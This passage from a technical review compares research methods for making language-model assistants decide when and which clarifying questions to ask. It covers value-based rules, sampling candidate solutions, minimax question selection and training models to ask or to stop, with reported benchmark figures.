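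Dong and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their clearest success was in choosing flights. The assistant saw which flight a user had picked in each of five earlier rounds, then had to choose one of three new ones for them. With GPT-4.1, the value rule earned an average reward of 0.36 after 1.5 questions. A fixed rule needed four questions to earn the same, and asking nothing earned 0.17. But in a shopping task with GPT-4.1, the value rule and a 90 per cent confidence threshold both scored 0.63 and asked the same number of questions.

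The results for guessing animals and diagnosing illnesses are harder to interpret. Dong and colleagues give 1.36 points as their largest gain, but they also compare a score of 14.14 with one of 11.49, which is a difference of 2.65. The two claims involve different models and different rivals:

| Model and penalty per question | Value rule | Best confidence threshold | Best fixed number of questions |
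|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.64 | 3.65 |
| GPT-4.1, 0.01 | 14.14 | 11.49 | 14.40 |
| GPT-4.1, 0.05 | 9.07 | 7.84 | 8.30 |

The gain of 1.36 is the value rule's lead over the best tuned alternative with Gemini. The gain of 2.65 is its lead over confidence thresholds alone with GPT-4.1, and that lead disappears when the comparison also includes asking a fixed number of questions. Even the 1.36 is doubtful, because another table in the same paper, apparently for the same games and penalty, lists Gemini at 4.05 with the value rule and 3.79 with a simple instruction to ask when necessary. That is a gain of only 0.26.

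Dong and colleagues also report that their method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. They don't list those conditions, and their tables show more than two shortfalls, including the three described earlier and some small ones in the shopping task. Still, the value rule usually seems to do about as well as a carefully tuned one without needing the tuning, and sometimes much better.

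GPT-4.1 was less reliable at judging when to stop. When the penalty for asking rose from 0.01 to 0.05, its questions about animals fell only from 11.8 to 11.5 per game. A fivefold increase should probably have had more effect, so the estimates of each question's value may have been too rough for the higher penalty to make much difference.

The games also gave the model a complete list of possibilities (100 animals and 15 illnesses), which a user's request does not.

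### Writing several solutions before choosing a question

In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025), the model writes its own varied set of solutions that fit the request, then several candidate questions. For each solution, it works out the answer to each question. It then asks the question with the highest information gain, treating all the solutions as equally likely.

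The idea is that models are better at solving problems than at thinking of good questions, so they should draft solutions to find out what to ask. To tidy the desktop, the assistant could draft twenty different versions. If half were sorted by date and half by project, it would have found that it should ask about layout, without anyone telling it that layout was an issue.

The test of this was a game of twenty questions, shortened to ten, in which the answer could be any animal. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini identified the animal sooner when they wrote five questions and chose one by checking them against twenty sample animals than when they wrote only one question. Checking against samples also worked better than having the model pick the best of its five questions itself. Questions chosen using the samples also ruled out more animals from a separate list of 500, so the twenty samples were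 a reasonable guide to a much larger set.

Weighting the animals by the model's probabilities made the method significantly worse than treating them as equally likely. The probabilities favoured animals the model tended to name, which were not necessarily the right ones. Any method that relies on a model's probabilities, including the value rule, could have the same problem.

The samples also have to be varied. When the researchers asked for a "diverse, and representative set" of ten animals, they got a sample that was noticeably more useful for comparing questions than a plain list of ten. With thirty animals, the wording made little difference. Later in the game, models suggested more animals that contradicted earlier answers, so the program had to check each one and discard any that didn't fit.

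A second experiment, on 48 programming problems, avoided some of these errors. The assistant asked either whether a test was correct or what the program should output for a given input. The researchers ran the candidate programs to find the answer each implied, so the model didn't have to guess. Choosing questions by information gain led to more correct programs after four questions. Questions about the expected output could reveal more than yes-or-no questions, but Kobalczyk and colleagues point out that people would find them harder to answer.

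Like any method based on information gain, theirs doesn't account for how much harm a wrong guess would do. It also doesn't determine whether a request is unclear enough to need a question, or when to stop asking. An assistant could combine it with the value rule by using the drafts as its list of possibilities and estimating how much harm each plan would do under each of them.

### Protecting the unluckiest user

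Choosing questions by information gain keeps the average number of questions low if the possibilities are equally likely, but some users may still have to answer many more than others. In *Game of Thought*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) try to keep the expected number low for every user by treating twenty questions as a contest against an opponent who picks the item that will take the longest to find.

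In the smallest example, the assistant must identify an item that is either Oppenheimer, Alan Turing or the film *A Beautiful Mind*. Each of the three possible questions separates a different item from the other two. If the assistant always starts with the same question, an opponent can choose an item that question doesn't single out and force it to ask a second. If it picks its first question at random, it has a one in three chance of identifying the item immediately, so it asks 5/3 questions on average, whichever item the opponent chooses.

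Choosing the order of questions at random is useful when an assistant serves many people, even though ordinary users aren't trying to make the conversation longer. It spreads the extra questions among users, so that people who want one particular thing don't always get the longest conversation, as they would with a fixed order.

Cui and colleagues also allow some items to matter more than others, as when a doctor needs to recognise a dangerous illness quickly. Suppose each question counts as 3 if the item is Oppenheimer and 2 if it is either of the others. If the first question singles out Oppenheimer three quarters of the time and each of the others one eighth of the time, the expected total is 3.75 for every item. If the three first questions were equally likely, the expected total for Oppenheimer would be 5.

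Planning the whole conversation in advance took five to six hours for just 25 items. For larger problems, a language model suggests a few questions at each step, and the program looks a limited number of questions ahead. It uses methods from game theory to decide how often to choose each question. Cui and colleagues report that, in every setting they tested, this shorter search did better in the worst case than prompting a model directly or using a search that assumed all items were equally likely.

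This worst case differs from the one in the minimax regret rule. The program guards against long conversations, but it keeps asking until only one item is left, so it never acts on a safe plan while still uncertain.

### Training a model to ask

All these methods need extra computation before each question. Another option is to train the model to ask well without them. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) does this with CIGAsk, which adds two rewards to the usual one for a correct final answer.

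One reward is for asking a useful question. After the simulated user replies, a separate copy of the model calculates how likely it would be to give the correct answer with the reply and without it. The more the reply raises that likelihood, the larger the reward. This copy stays unchanged throughout training, because otherwise the standard for a useful question would shift as the model learned.

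The other reward depends on whether the model asks at the right time. The model gains 0.3 if it asks about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 if it doesn't. It also loses 0.3 if it asks about a clear request, but gains nothing for answering one directly.

Li and colleagues trained small Qwen2.5 models, with GPT-4o playing the user. In one case, the user asked about a financial table covering 2018 and 2019 without saying which year. A model that had only been given instructions asked for "more context", got the same request back in different words, and gave a wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant and answered correctly.

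On 1,952 financial questions, the larger trained model scored 0.795 for answer accuracy. It asked about 87 per cent of ambiguous requests and 26 per cent of clear ones. Before training, a version that could choose whether to ask scored 0.481, and it asked about clear requests (41 per cent) more often than ambiguous ones (33 per cent).

The improvement is large, but a rate of 26 per cent still means many unnecessary questions, because only about 16 per cent of the requests in this collection are ambiguous. At these rates, roughly three in five of the trained model's questions would go to people whose request was already clear.

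Without the timing reward, the model asked for clarification on only 17 per cent of ambiguous requests. Without the usefulness reward, it still asked for clarification on 76 per cent, but its answers after asking were less accurate. These figures come from a single training run with a simulated user who always cooperated.

The timing reward also ignores how serious an ambiguity is, so a model would be rewarded equally for asking about desktop layout and about deleting files. A developer could make the reward larger when a wrong guess would do more harm, but would then need examples labelled for harm as well as ambiguity.

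### Training a model to stop

*CaRT* presents a way to train an assistant to recognise when it has asked enough. The researchers started with simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient. After each answer, they had another model attempt a diagnosis 50 times to measure how much the conversation had revealed.

They looked for conversations in which one answer raised the success rate by at least 50 percentage points. For each one, they made a second version that differed only in the last question and answer, which revealed too little for a reliable diagnosis. They then trained a small model to stop in the first version and continue in the second, and included a written reason for each decision.

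The two versions are the same length, so the model can't learn when to stop from the length of a conversation alone. A model trained on ordinary examples seemed to rely on length, since it became more likely to stop as the conversation got longer, whatever the patient had said. The untrained model rarely stopped.

The trained model chose better moments to stop than both of these, and it made more correct diagnoses than it would have by always stopping after a fixed number of questions equal to its average. Its advantage was smaller on skin conditions, which were not in its training examples. On those, the untrained model and the one trained on ordinary examples did worse than stopping after a fixed number of questions.

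In a separate test, the researchers had models judge whether each of 102 conversations contained enough information, which half of them did. The untrained model was right 57 per cent of the time. Training on the paired conversations without written reasons raised this to 85 per cent, but training with the reasons included raised it only to 66 per cent. The researchers argue that the reasons still help the model handle unfamiliar cases, and some of their other tests support this, but there is stronger evidence that the paired conversations help.

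The trained model also had no control over the questions, which came from a separate model. It learned to recognise when the conversation contained enough information for a diagnosis, but it had no measure of how serious a wrong diagnosis would be. An assistant trained this way might stop asking questions once it was fairly sure that it could delete the strays, even though a mistaken deletion could do enough harm that it should be nearly certain first.

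### Old methods and new models

The methods for choosing questions have mostly not been tested on the newest models. The models that learned to stop in *CaRT* were Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-1.7B, and Li and colleagues used models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Kobalczyk and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama 3 models, and Dong and colleagues used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. None of these studies included any of the four models in Ask2Decide. The test of the value rule with GPT-5.4-mini, described earlier, is more recent, but it used factual questions in which no mistake had very serious consequences.

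Newer models may need less help choosing questions. Kobalczyk and colleagues found that their method improved GPT-4o-mini much less than the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo, and the benefit could shrink further as models improve. But GPT-6.1 Sol still learned almost as many useless facts as useful ones on the larger planning tasks, so it has plenty of room to improve. Running the same tasks with a value or regret calculation added would show how much these methods can help.
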